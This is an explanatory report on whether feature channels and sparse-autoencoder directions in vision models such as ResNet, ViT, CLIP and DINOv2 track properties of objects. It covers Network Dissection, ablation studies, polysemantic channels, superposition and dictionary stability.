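# Feature channels in vision models and whether they track properties of objects

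## Channels, features and objects in a vision model

A vision model is a neural network that turns an image into a large array of numbers, called activations, which a further component uses to produce an output such as a label or a matching caption. For more than a decade, researchers in a field called mechanistic interpretability have tried to interpret these activations piece by piece, on the hypothesis that separate parts of the array represent separate things, such as redness, wheels or dogs. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), traces its modern form to Zeiler and Fergus, who in 2014 visualised the filters of the image classifier AlexNet and found edges in the early layers and increasingly complex patterns in deeper ones. It is less clear when such interpretations are correct, and whether the parts correspond to the objects in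 the scene or to something that tends to accompany them.

### From an image to an array of activations

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a grid with three numbers (red, green, blue) at each point. A convolutional network processes this grid with small filters. A filter three pixels wide and three high covers 27 numbers at a time, with a weight for each. At each position, the network multiplies the numbers by their weights, adds up the products, adds a constant and, in the most common design, replaces a negative result with zero. Sliding the filter across the whole image produces a two-dimensional grid of results, called a feature map, with high values wherever the image locally matches the filter's pattern.

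A layer has many filters, so its output is a stack of such maps, with dimensions height by width by channels. Each filter in the next layer runs over that stack and usually takes in all its channels at once. Later layers have coarser grids and more channels. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, ends with 2,048 maps of 7 by 7 cells each. It then averages each map over its 49 cells, which gives 2,048 numbers for the whole image, and the final classifier uses these as its input.

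*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, or ViT. The model cuts an image of height H and width W into square patches of P by P pixels, which gives N = HW/P² patches. With 224-pixel images and 16-pixel patches, N is 196, a grid of 14 by 14. The model flattens the pixels of each patch into a list, multiplies the list by a trained matrix to get a vector of fixed length (768 numbers in ViT-Base, the smallest version in the paper), and adds a trained vector for the patch's position. It then puts one more vector, the class token, in front of the 196. The class token doesn't correspond to any patch.

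All 197 vectors pass through a series of layers, 12 of them in ViT-Base. In each layer, self-attention first gives every vector a weighted mixture of information from all the vectors, and then a small network transforms each vector separately. Both steps add their result to the existing vector, so each vector has the same number of entries throughout. The output is a set of patch tokens, one vector per patch, and the class token, a summary vector for the image. Other models build the summary vector by pooling over the patch tokens.

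Both architectures therefore produce a grid of positions with a long list of numbers at each. Reading one of a ViT's 768 coordinates across all the patch tokens gives a 14 by 14 map that looks much like a feature map. Dosovitskiy and colleagues note that a convolutional network has locality and two-dimensional neighbourhoods built into every layer, while self-attention is global from the start. A ViT's token for the top left corner may therefore already carry information about the bottom right. In both architectures, the array has an axis for position and an axis for channel but none for objects, so its layout doesn't show which positions belong to the same object.

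### The models that recur

A handful of trained models turn up again and again in the experiments, and they differ mainly in their training task.

- Supervised ViT: the original recipe, in which the model learns to predict the label attached to each image, on sets ranging from ImageNet (1.3 million images, 1,000 classes) to Google's in-house JFT (303 million images).
- CLIP: Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million image-text pairs, to predict which text goes with which image.
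- SigLIP: Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, kept the matching task but made every image-text pair a separate yes-or-no decision, where CLIP scores each pair against all the others in the batch.
- MAE, the masked autoencoder: He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, hid about 75% of the patches and trained the model to fill in the missing pixels.
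- DINOv2: Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, used 142 million images with no labels and no text, and trained a "student" network to match the outputs of a "teacher" (a running average of the student's own past weights) when the student sees a different crop of the image or has some patches masked.
- DINOv3: Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, scaled that recipe up to 6.7 billion parameters and roughly 1.7 billion images, and added a training phase that protects the patch tokens.

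CLIP's image encoder comes in convolutional and ViT versions, and DINOv3 has smaller convolutional versions, so an experimenter can sometimes vary the architecture while keeping the training method roughly fixed. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) extends SigLIP's training with captioning, describing and locating image regions, and, for the last fifth of training, self-distillation and masked prediction similar to those used in the DINO models.

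These tasks train different vectors. CLIP's loss compares one vector per image with one vector per text, so it shapes the patch tokens only through what they contribute to the image vector. MAE's loss is computed only on the pixels of the hidden patches. DINOv2's loss has one term for the class token and another for the patch tokens. Siméoni and colleagues found that the balance between the two can shift when training runs for longer. Accuracy at classifying whole images kept rising, but accuracy at segmentation (labelling each region of the image) fell after about 200,000 steps, and in the largest model it ended up below its early level. Over the same period the patch tokens grew more similar to the class token, and the tokens of unrelated patches began to resemble each other. Gram anchoring counters this by comparing every pair of patch tokens in an image and penalising the model when the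 pattern of similarities drifts from that of an earlier, cleaner checkpoint. A patch token therefore describes its own patch only partly, and how much it does so depends on the training.

The training set-up also affects how easily information can be read from a model's features. MAE trains its encoder with a decoder, which turns the encoder's output back into pixels and is discarded after training. When He and colleagues deepened the decoder from one block to eight, the ImageNet accuracy of a linear classifier on the frozen encoder rose from 65.5% to 73.5%. When they retrained the whole encoder for the task, decoder depth made almost no difference (84.8% versus 84.9%). They attribute the lower linear score to the encoder's last layers, which do more of the pixel reconstruction when the decoder is shallow. A low score from a simple classifier therefore does not necessarily mean that the model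 discarded the information.

### Words for the model and words for the world

The word "feature" causes confusion because researchers use it for different things. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, call the notion "central yet elusive". In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), a feature can be a neuron, a direction or a component of a circuit (a subnetwork responsible for some behaviour), all of which are units inside the model that a researcher can intervene on. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), a feature is a pattern in the input data. The model encodes this pattern along a direction called the "feature vector", and the "feature activation" is how strongly the pattern is present. People who build vision models often use "features" to mean the model's whole output, as Oquab and colleagues do when they write of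 "general-purpose visual features". Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) use "image features" in the same way in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*.

The meaning of "concept" varies in the same way. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information identifiable across contexts, such as "a dog" or "the colour red", and allow for concepts with no human name. But a "concept activation vector", a standard tool, is a direction in the model's activations.

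In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) explain the confusion using a long-standing distinction in philosophy of mind between the vehicle of a representation (the internal signal that does the representing) and its content (the external condition it represents). For example, a neuron might be the vehicle, and a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge might be its content.

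The definition of a feature matters because some definitions settle this report's questions in advance. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) considers three definitions and leans towards the last, on which features are properties of the input that a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron to representing. Its example is curve detectors, which appear repeatedly in vision models. The paper acknowledges that this definition is slightly circular. The definition also makes it meaningless to ask whether a feature tracks a property of the input, because the feature is that property. Barez and colleagues instead define features as geometric structures in the model's activation space, but they also require that a feature's activation predict the concept and matter causally to the concept's expression. A candidate that fails these requirements is therefore not a feature on their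 definition. It is more convenient to have a word for the candidate, so this report uses the terms as follows.

- A *channel* is one coordinate of a layer's activations: one feature map in a convolutional network, one dimension of the token vectors in a ViT. Many authors call it a neuron or a unit.
- A *direction* is a weighted combination of channels, treated as one axis. To get its value, multiply each channel's activation by its weight and add up the products. A channel is the special case with one weight of 1 and the rest 0.
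- A *feature* is a channel or direction that somebody proposes as a unit of content. The proposal can be wrong.
- An *attribute* is a property in the world, such as red or square.
- An *object-level property* belongs to a particular object in the scene: its colour, shape, identity or extent. "There is red in the image" does not report one; "the square is red" does.

A model may store more features than it has channels by representing them as directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition. Researchers therefore look beyond single channels and search for these directions with sparse autoencoders, small networks that express activations as a sum of a few learned directions.

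Probing, feature visualization and ablation are three techniques for examining features. A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a model's frozen activations to test what information can be read from them. *Feature visualization* finds or synthesises images that activate a given channel or direction as strongly as possible, so that people can guess what it responds to. *Ablation* removes a feature from the activations while the model runs, to see how the output changes.

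### Two images and three questions

Picture two drawings on the same grey background, identical in layout.

| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Left | red square | blue square |
| Right | blue circle | red circle |

Both images contain something red, something blue, a square and a circle. They differ only in which shape has which colour. A person sees the difference at once and could describe it in a few words.

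Three questions arise about any model that processes them:

1. Is a feature a separate content? That is, does the channel or direction stand for one thing, or for a mixture of unrelated things?
2. Does the feature track a property of the object? A feature tracks a property when it goes on following that property after someone has changed or removed its usual correlates.
3. Does splitting the activations into features keep the objects? Keeping them requires binding, which means representing which attributes, or which image patches, belong to the same object.

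Separate feature channels do not by themselves show that a model tracks the properties of objects. Suppose a model's summary vector contains four channels, one each for red, blue, square and circle, and none of them responds to anything else.

Whether the channels track properties of objects is still an open question. In these drawings a red surface and red pixels always occur together, so the "red" channel could be following either. If a red lamp shines on a white square, the pixels turn red but the surface stays white. A channel that switches on in this case is following the light that reaches the camera, which is a coherent content but not the colour of the object. The "square" channel has the same problem, because the square has the only right-angled corners in either picture and a corner detector would pass every test that the pair allows. Four loose corners scattered over the background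 would show whether the channel is detecting corners. If every square in the training set had been on the left, the channel could also be following position. Williams and colleagues raise the general problem when they ask what makes a representation represent cats, and not dogs or cat-shaped things. Knowing that a channel is unmixed does not help much, since "cat-shaped thing" is as unmixed a content as "cat".

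Suppose the channels also track properties of objects, so that the "red" channel responds to surface colour under any lighting and the "square" channel responds to real squares wherever they are. For both image A and image B, the channels correctly indicate that red, blue, square and circle are present. Because the two lists are identical, the list alone doesn't show which object is red. This is an informal version of an argument about swapped attributes, which also has a stricter form.

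Real models have ways to pair colour with shape that the four-channel toy model lacks. Their patch tokens keep positions, so "red" and "square" might peak in the same cells of the grid. A model might also have a single channel for red squares, or store the pairing in a pattern across many channels that no single feature expresses. In that last case, the full activations would distinguish image A from image B, and the pairing would be lost only when a researcher replaced those activations with a list of features. A failure to separate the two images can therefore come from the model or from the decomposition, so an experiment has to examine both.

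## Does a single channel carry a single content?

The toy model assumed that each of its four channels responds to one thing, which researchers have to establish in a real network. The strongest case for this comes from studies of convolutional networks between 2017 and 2021. Those networks were small by present standards, and researchers have since looked beyond channels for units to explain. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) lists channels alongside directions and the features of sparse autoencoders. The reasons for this wider search are easiest to see in the older studies.

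### Matching channels to labelled regions

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) scored each channel on how well it marked where a concept appears in an image.

1. Collect images in which people have labelled regions. Their dataset, Broden, merges several existing collections and covers objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. The scoring used 1,197 concepts.
2. Run every image through the network and record the channel's map. Find the threshold that the channel exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions.
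3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image and mark every point above the threshold. This gives a mask M of the places where the channel is most active.
4. For each concept, compare M with the labelled region L. The score is intersection over union, IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|, the number of pixels in both divided by the number in at least one. Both counts run over the whole dataset before the division.
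5. Give the channel the label with the highest score, and count it as a detector if the score exceeds 0.04.

A layer's score is then its number of unique detectors, meaning the number of different concepts that at least one channel detects.

A cut-off of 0.04 is low. If M and L each cover 1,000 pixels, they need to share only 77 to reach it. It is low partly because M covers about 0.5% of positions, so a concept that fills 5% of the pixels can't score much above 0.1 even if every active position falls inside it. A channel at the cut-off may therefore mark a small part of the right object very reliably, or it may be active mostly on other things, and the score alone doesn't distinguish the two.

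Bau and colleagues also checked their automatic labels against human judgments, using an AlexNet trained to classify places. Earlier work had supplied human-written descriptions of its channels. In the last convolutional layer, raters agreed with those descriptions for 194 of 256 channels. For these 194, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, while a second group accepted 91% of the human-written ones. In the first layer, where Broden has few suitable words, the figures were 37% and 82%. Human annotators described one channel as detecting windows, while the algorithm matched it to a chequered texture. Most windows with panes are chequered, so both labels fit the images, although only "windows" names an object.

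Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, repeated the exercise with a slightly different threshold on a version of the convolutional network VGG-16 trained to sort images into 365 kinds of scene. The 512 channels of its last convolutional layer matched 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Channel 150 came to respond to airplanes, although the network was trained without object labels and its scene classes included "airfield" and "hangar" but not "airplane". A threshold on that channel's peak activation separated airliners and warplanes from all other ImageNet classes with 85.6% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The channel's IoU for airplanes was only 9.0%, which suggests that a channel with a modest overlap score can still be a fairly good detector.

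A matching label shows what a channel's activity coincides with, but not how the network produces it. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Circuits project, which tried to explain this for InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The project's best-known case is curve detectors. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) examined how these channels respond to curves of different orientations and radii, and found such channels in several vision models. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) worked out from InceptionV1's weights how the network computes the curve response, and rebuilt the algorithm as a separate artificial network. This is much better evidence for the label "curve" than an overlap score, because the label is unlikely to be an accident of the test images if somebody can read a mechanism for detecting curves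 from the weights and get it to work elsewhere.

Even a curve channel doesn't fully specify a curve on its own. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, describe a curve's orientation as a "tuning dimension", a property of the stimulus that accounts for much of the variation in a whole group of channels. A moderate value in one curve channel could mean a faint curve at the channel's preferred angle or a strong curve at a slightly different angle. To tell which, one has to look at the neighbouring channels in the family.

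### Is there anything special about channels?

A count of the channels that detect concepts means little unless it is compared with how well other directions in the layer's activation space do. A layer with 256 channels has infinitely many such directions, and if most of them matched concepts just as well, there would be no reason to single out the channels.

One reason to expect channels to differ from other axes is that convolutional networks replace negative values with zero separately in each channel. If a network only multiplied and added, one could rotate a layer's activations (replace the channels with an equal number of new perpendicular axes) and build the reverse rotation into the next layer's weights. The output would stay the same, and nothing would distinguish the old axes from the new ones. With zeroing, the result depends on the choice of axes. For example, if two channels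 have the values 3 and −1, zeroing the negative value gives 3 and 0. Rotating the pair clockwise by 45 degrees, zeroing the negative value and rotating back gives 1 and 1. A network can suppress one content without touching another if each has its own channel, which gives training some incentive to line contents up with channels.

It is only an incentive, and it is weaker for some kinds of channel. In a vision transformer, the corresponding nonlinearity acts on the hidden units of the small network inside each layer, not on the 768 coordinates of the token vector, so the argument for ResNet channels doesn't apply directly to the channels of a ViT's patch tokens.

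Early evidence suggested that single channels are no more meaningful than random directions in the space of activations. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) picked the held-out images that activated a given channel most, then did the same for random directions. With handwritten digits, the top images for a single channel shared some visible property, such as a round stroke at the bottom, but so did the top images for a random direction. The results looked similar for AlexNet on photographs. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the semantic information is in the space as a whole, not in the individual channels.

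Bau and colleagues tested this claim by applying a random rotation to the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer and running their labelling procedure on the new axes. The number of unique detectors fell by 80%. With partial rotations, it fell gradually as the rotation increased. The next layer could undo the rotation, so the rotated activations contain the same information as the originals. The drop therefore reflects only how well single axes line up with human concepts.

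Much of the disagreement arises because Szegedy and colleagues judged by eye, from a handful of top images per direction. The images that most strongly activate any direction tend to resemble each other, because the network gives similar images similar activations, and a viewer can nearly always describe the resemblance. Bau and colleagues required activations to match labels fixed in advance, in the right part of the image and across a whole dataset. Channels pass this harder test far more often than random axes do. But each random axis mixes all 256 channels, which makes it a weak comparison, so the result doesn't show whether well-chosen directions would do better than channels.

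How well channels line up with concepts also depends on the training. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales each channel's activations during training, significantly lowered the detector count in AlexNet. Bau and colleagues suggest that it makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes as it learns. On the other hand, ResNet had more unique detectors than the three other architectures they compared, and ResNets use batch normalisation throughout. (Their last layers also have many more channels, which gives them more chances to match something.)

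### Removing channels one at a time

A channel could match a label perfectly and still have no effect on the network's output. Ablation tests for such an effect, usually by setting one channel to zero and measuring how much worse the network performs.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used ablation to test whether the channels that look most meaningful matter most. They measured how selective a channel is for one class with the index

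selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the channel's mean activation on its favourite class and μ_rest its mean on all the others. The index is 0 for a channel that treats all classes alike and 1 for a channel that is active for one class only. Selectivity turned out to be a poor guide to importance. In a small network for handwritten digits, its rank correlation with the damage from ablation was 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing the more selective channels tended to do less harm. Early layers produced most of that negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues warned that methods based on highly selective single units might be misleading, though they noted that they had measured selectivity for classes and not for features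 in general.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that averaging over classes hides the effect. They removed a channel that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on "youth hostel" fell by 23 percentage points and on "bedroom" by 15. A 23-point loss in one class lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.06 points. Removing a waterfall channel lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points. For more than half of the channels in the last convolutional layer, removing the channel lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

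Picking the worst of 365 classes for each channel will exaggerate the damage from removing it, since accuracy on some classes will drop by chance. Zhou and colleagues ran a good control for this. They rotated the layer at random, removed the rotated axes one by one, and picked the worst class for each in the same way, and found smaller drops. They also found that removing a more selective channel causes a larger drop in its worst class but, as Morcos and colleagues had reported, less damage overall.

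In their 2020 study of VGG-16, Bau and colleagues guarded against chance more directly by ranking channels on training images, then measuring on held-out images how much removing them hurt accuracy. For "ski resort", the four most important channels of the last convolutional layer detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing these four lowered accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while accuracy over all scenes barely changed (53.3% to 52.6%). When they kept those 20 and removed the other 492, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that some units mattered for most classes, some for specific classes and some not at all.

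This shows that single channels can affect what a network does in ways that fit their labels, but it leaves open whether a channel has one content. When Zhou and colleagues removed a channel that seemed to respond to trade signs on a white background, the network got worse at recognizing the classes "ambulance", "tow truck" and "pop bottle". The channel could have been responding to one feature they share, lettering on a pale surface. But removing a channel that responded separately to vehicle doors and to bottle labels would produce the same list.

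### Channels with more than one content

Some channels seem to respond to unrelated things. The leading example in *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) is a channel whose most activating images show shaggy dogs and mazes. Another channel in the study responds to both lipstick and wild boar. Such channels are called polysemantic, while channels that respond to a single thing are called monosemantic.

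*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) gave an earlier hint of this. It tried to synthesise the preferred images of hidden units in a network's fully connected layers, and for one unit it kept producing a blend of a yellow dog and a bathtub, whatever the starting point. The Circuits researchers, whose project has the best example of a clean channel, also reported mixed ones, as the Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out.

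Any measure of polysemanticity needs a standard for which contents are related, and whether a channel counts as mixed depends on that standard. Bau and colleagues found a channel in GoogLeNet that responds to horses and dogs, and they read it as a generalisation, though one could also list it as two contents. "Horse or dog" sounds like one thing because English has words such as "animal" for what they share. A channel that responds to dogs and mazes seems more mixed because no common word covers both, but it may be responding to the dense patterns of winding lines found in both shaggy coats and mazes.

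Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, rely mostly on CLIP to judge whether a channel carries a single content. They take the 50 image patches that activate a channel most, convert them to vectors with CLIP's image encoder, and sort the vectors into two to five clusters. They then score how well separated the clusters are, how closely the clusters match the images' class labels, and how clearly CLIP prefers one name for each cluster over the next best. They compare each score with a chance distribution, rescale it so that 0.5 means chance level and 1 means far above it, and multiply the three. In ResNet-50, the median channel in the last block scored higher than three quarters of the channels in the block before it.

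There are several reasons not to lean on this result.

- The chance distribution for cluster separation comes from rotating the vectors at random. A rotation leaves all distances between the vectors unchanged, so the separation should come out the same, and the comparison can't show that it exceeds chance.
- Gupta and Kumar give two very different figures for how well the index tells real channels in the last block from the chance baseline, 0.599 and 0.987, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing.
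- The ranking of channels is unstable. Using 40 patches where the main analysis uses 50 gives a ranking that correlates with the original at only about 0.42.
- In a causal test on ten high-scoring channels, they replaced the most activating patch of an image with a patch from the channel's other cluster, and the activation fell significantly. A channel that responds to both contents should have stayed active.

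Mixing may well increase with depth, but it would take a sturdier index to show it.

### Splitting a mixed channel

A mixed channel, such as one that responds to both dogs and mazes, computes its value from the channels in the previous layer, and dog images presumably activate a different set of those channels than maze images do. Two of the splitting methods look for this difference using the same quantity. For each channel in the previous layer, they multiply its activation by the rate at which the mixed channel's value changes with it. The resulting numbers form a profile of how much each of those channels contributed to the response.

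Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, compare average profiles between classes. They look for channels that contribute substantially to the network's output for two different ImageNet classes. Some of these channels detect something the classes share, as with two breeds of dog. To find the others, Hesse and colleagues compute the cosine similarity of the two average profiles, which is 1 for profiles with the same proportions and 0 for unrelated ones. They count a channel as polysemantic if the similarity is below 0.5. Channel 1660 in ResNet-50's last convolutional layer is relevant to both "digital clock" and "cauliflower", with a similarity of 0.47.

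They then rewire the network. Sort the mixed channel's incoming connections into three groups: A, which matters mainly for clocks, B, which matters mainly for cauliflowers, and C, the rest. Hesse and colleagues build one new channel from A and C, another from B and C, and a residual channel from C alone. Adding the first two and subtracting the residual gives

(A + C) + (B + C) − C = A + B + C,

which is the original channel. The network's output therefore stays the same, while the clock response and the cauliflower response now have separate channels that one can examine with the usual tools.

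Across all the channels that Hesse and colleagues classed as polysemantic in that layer, the new channel for the matching class had on average 114% or 125% of the original activation, and the channel for the other class had −9% or −21%. The residual was close to zero. The new channels separated the two classes cleanly on images that they had not used for the split. But the procedure optimises for this separation, which doesn't show that each new channel has a single content. A synthesised image for the clock channel still showed faint cauliflower patterns.

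Dreyer and colleagues don't change the weights or use class labels. They take the 100 images that activate a channel most, compute a profile for each image, and sort the profiles into clusters, usually two. Each cluster stands for a "virtual" channel, and they assign a new image to the cluster whose centre is nearest its profile. They tested this on the penultimate layers of three ResNets by cropping the relevant part of each image and measuring distances between the crops in CLIP's embedding space. Their clusters were tighter and further apart than those from an earlier method that clusters the layer's whole activations, and came close to what DINOv2 achieves by comparing the crops directly. The whole activations also vary with objects that are irrelevant to the channel's response, such as airplanes or boats when the channel responds to vegetation on the horizon. The profiles are largely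 unaffected by such objects.

Both methods are limited by the assumption that different routes to a channel mean different contents. A channel that responds to dog heads facing either way might draw on separate left-facing and right-facing channels in the layer below. Its profiles would then form two clusters, and the methods would split a channel that has a single content. The methods can also fail to separate two contents when the channels in the layer below are mixed. If dogs and mazes reach the channel through the same lower channels, their profiles will look alike.

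Each method also misses some cases. Hesse and colleagues find only mixtures that divide along class labels, two at a time, with thresholds they chose by hand. A channel that responds to both snow and skis never becomes a candidate if both occur in the same class. PURE assigns each image to one virtual channel, so an image that contains both a dog and a maze goes to either the dog channel or the maze channel, although the original channel may be responding to both in different places. Because PURE relies on the 100 most activating images, it can also miss contents that activate the channel only moderately.

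*SPICE* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) removes two of the restrictions. It determines the number of clusters for each channel automatically, whereas PURE needs the number in advance, and it avoids propagation rules tied to one architecture. The paper compares polysemanticity across convolutional networks and transformers, and across depth. This comparison matters because most evidence on single channels comes from convolutional networks, while most vision models now in use are transformers.

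Splitting a channel cannot recover a content that is spread across many channels. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) describes this spreading as one explanation of why channels look mixed, since each channel then holds fragments of several features. Superposition has the same effect. Dividing such a channel by its inputs yields cleaner fragments of "dog" and "maze", but recovering the whole of either requires combining channels.

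## Directions and sparse dictionaries as the separate parts

Something represented across many channels can still be simple to describe if it always uses the same combination of them. "Dog" would be a direction in the layer's activation space, and a dog in the image would push the activations along that direction. Researchers who look beyond channels usually start from the stronger idea that the whole activation vector is a sum of such contributions, with only a few present at a time. If they are right, a layer has separate parts even where every channel responds to a mixture of things, and the remaining task is to find the directions.

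### The linear representation hypothesis

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, a study of DINOv2, write the linear representation hypothesis as an equation. In slightly different notation, an activation vector x with n channels is

x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ.

Each dᵢ is a direction of length 1, and its coefficient zᵢ is the amount of it in x. The equation by itself rules out almost nothing, because one can build any vector out of n independent directions. The hypothesis gets its substance from three conditions:

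- There are many more directions than channels (m ≫ n).
- The directions are nearly perpendicular, so the dot product of any two of them is close to zero.
- Only a few coefficients, at most k, are non-zero for any given x.

A space with 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with the dimension. Two directions picked at random in that space typically have a dot product of about 0.04 in magnitude. This makes superposition possible, but it also causes interference, since each active feature slightly disturbs the reading of the others.

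### Three features in two channels

The smallest example of superposition has two channels and three features. Take three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and suppose they stand for red, square and wheel:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2), d₃ = (−½, −√3/2).

Any two of the feature directions have a dot product of −½. A feature's value is the dot product of the activation vector with the feature's direction, or zero if that result is negative.

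| True coefficients (red, square, wheel) | Activation vector | Dot products | After zeroing negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (½, √3/2) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| (2, 2, 1) | (½, √3/2) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Three features share two channels. When only one feature is active, the readout is perfect. When two are active, the readout identifies the right two, but each subtracts ½ from the other's reading, so both appear at half strength. When all three are equally active, they cancel out.

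The rows for (1, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 1) have the same activation vector because the three directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount to all three coefficients changes nothing. The vector doesn't show whether the network has stored "red and square" or "a lot of red, a lot of square and some wheel". We can prefer (1, 1, 0) because it has fewer non-zero coefficients, but this assumes sparsity rather than observing it. It is also the sparsest choice only if coefficients can't be negative. Otherwise (0, 0, −1), a negative amount of wheel, gives the same vector with a single active feature.

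The overlaps in this example are much larger than the hypothesis allows, and the ambiguity usually shrinks when there are many channels and few active features. But some ambiguity remains in principle, and a decomposition into directions always depends partly on assumptions about what makes a decomposition good.

*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) distinguishes the direction along which a network writes a concept from the direction that reads it out. Suppose the network in the plane never stores wheels. It still writes red along (1, 0), but the best way to read red is now to take the dot product with (1, 1/√3), which gives exactly 1 for red and exactly 0 for square. If wheels are possible too, no direction in the plane can read red while ignoring both of the others. Researchers can use the reading direction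 to find where in an image a concept is present, and push along the writing direction to see how the output changes. A map made with the reading direction and an intervention made with the writing direction may therefore not be about the same thing.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

In practice nobody knows the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder learns them by trying to compress activations into a few coefficients and rebuild them. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, give the steps for the now standard TopK version, which they train with a dictionary of 8,192 entries:

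1. Encode. Subtract a learned average b from the activation vector x, multiply by a learned matrix W_e and add a constant for each entry: π = W_e(x − b) + c. This gives one number per dictionary entry.
2. Apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.
3. Apply TopK, which keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. The result is the list of coefficients z.
4. Decode. Multiply by a second learned matrix and add the average back: x̂ = W_d z + b. The columns of W_d are the dictionary's directions, each of length 1.
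5. Measure the loss ‖x − x̂‖², the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt vector, and adjust the matrices to reduce it.

Training the dictionary uses no labels and leaves the vision model's weights unchanged. Researchers name the entries afterwards, usually by looking at the images that activate them.

Older designs leave out the TopK step. The one in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) instead adds the sum of the coefficients, multiplied by a constant, to the loss, so that training favours few, small coefficients. Such a penalty also shrinks coefficients that should be large and leaves some entries permanently inactive. TopK avoids the shrinkage by fixing the number of active entries directly. But someone has to choose k, simple and crowded images get the same k, and changing k after training worsens reconstruction.

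The encoder has only one linear step before the ReLU, which limits how well it can undo superposition. In the plane above, no encoder weights give the right coefficients for every input with one or two active features. If the red coefficient is 1 for red alone, red with square and red with wheel, it must be 1 for every input, including inputs without red. A sparse autoencoder can therefore get the coefficients wrong even when its dictionary contains exactly the right directions.

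### Patch tokens or summary vectors

The same training method produces different descriptions depending on which vectors it compresses. Jacquier and colleagues train on one vector per image from CLIP, SigLIP 2 and a supervised ViT, with k between 32 and 128. Each image becomes a single list of at most 128 entries without positions, like the list of four channels for the coloured shapes. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (Järve, Khajuria and colleagues, 2026) also uses a summary vector, the class token, and treats the entries only as "candidate" features.

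Fel, Wang and colleagues trained their dictionary of 32,000 entries on every token of DINOv2. Their version of the model has 256 patch tokens and five tokens that correspond to no patch, which are the class token and four extra tokens called "registers". Each of the 261 tokens has its own 8 active entries, so we can map where an entry is active across the image and check whether two entries are active in the same place.

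Such a map can be badly misleading about where the content is. Training on patch tokens keeps positions, but it does not guarantee that an entry active at a position describes what is there. For several ImageNet classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, Fel, Wang and colleagues found that one of the three most important entries for the class is active nearly everywhere except on the animal. When they removed the animal from the image, the entry switched off, so it does not simply detect background. They call these "Elsewhere" concepts, and their content seems to be something like "there is a rabbit, but not here". Hundreds of other entries are active only on the registers and respond to properties of the whole image, such as lighting style or motion blur.

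### Different runs, different dictionaries

A low reconstruction error shows that a dictionary describes the activations well, but not that its entries are the model's own parts. The most direct reason for doubt is that training the same autoencoder twice can give two different dictionaries. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) reports four runs on the same DINOv2 activations, more than 250 million tokens, with only the random seed changed. The dictionaries' cosine stability, which would be 1 if they were identical, was around 0.5. If two dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well but contain different entries, at most one of them can be the list of the model's parts.

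To improve stability, *Archetypal SAE* requires every direction in the dictionary to be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Fel, Wang and colleagues used 128,000 cluster centres from ImageNet activations as the points to average. The restriction keeps directions close to what the model produces, and they found that it raised stability to the level of older dictionary learning methods without hurting reconstruction.

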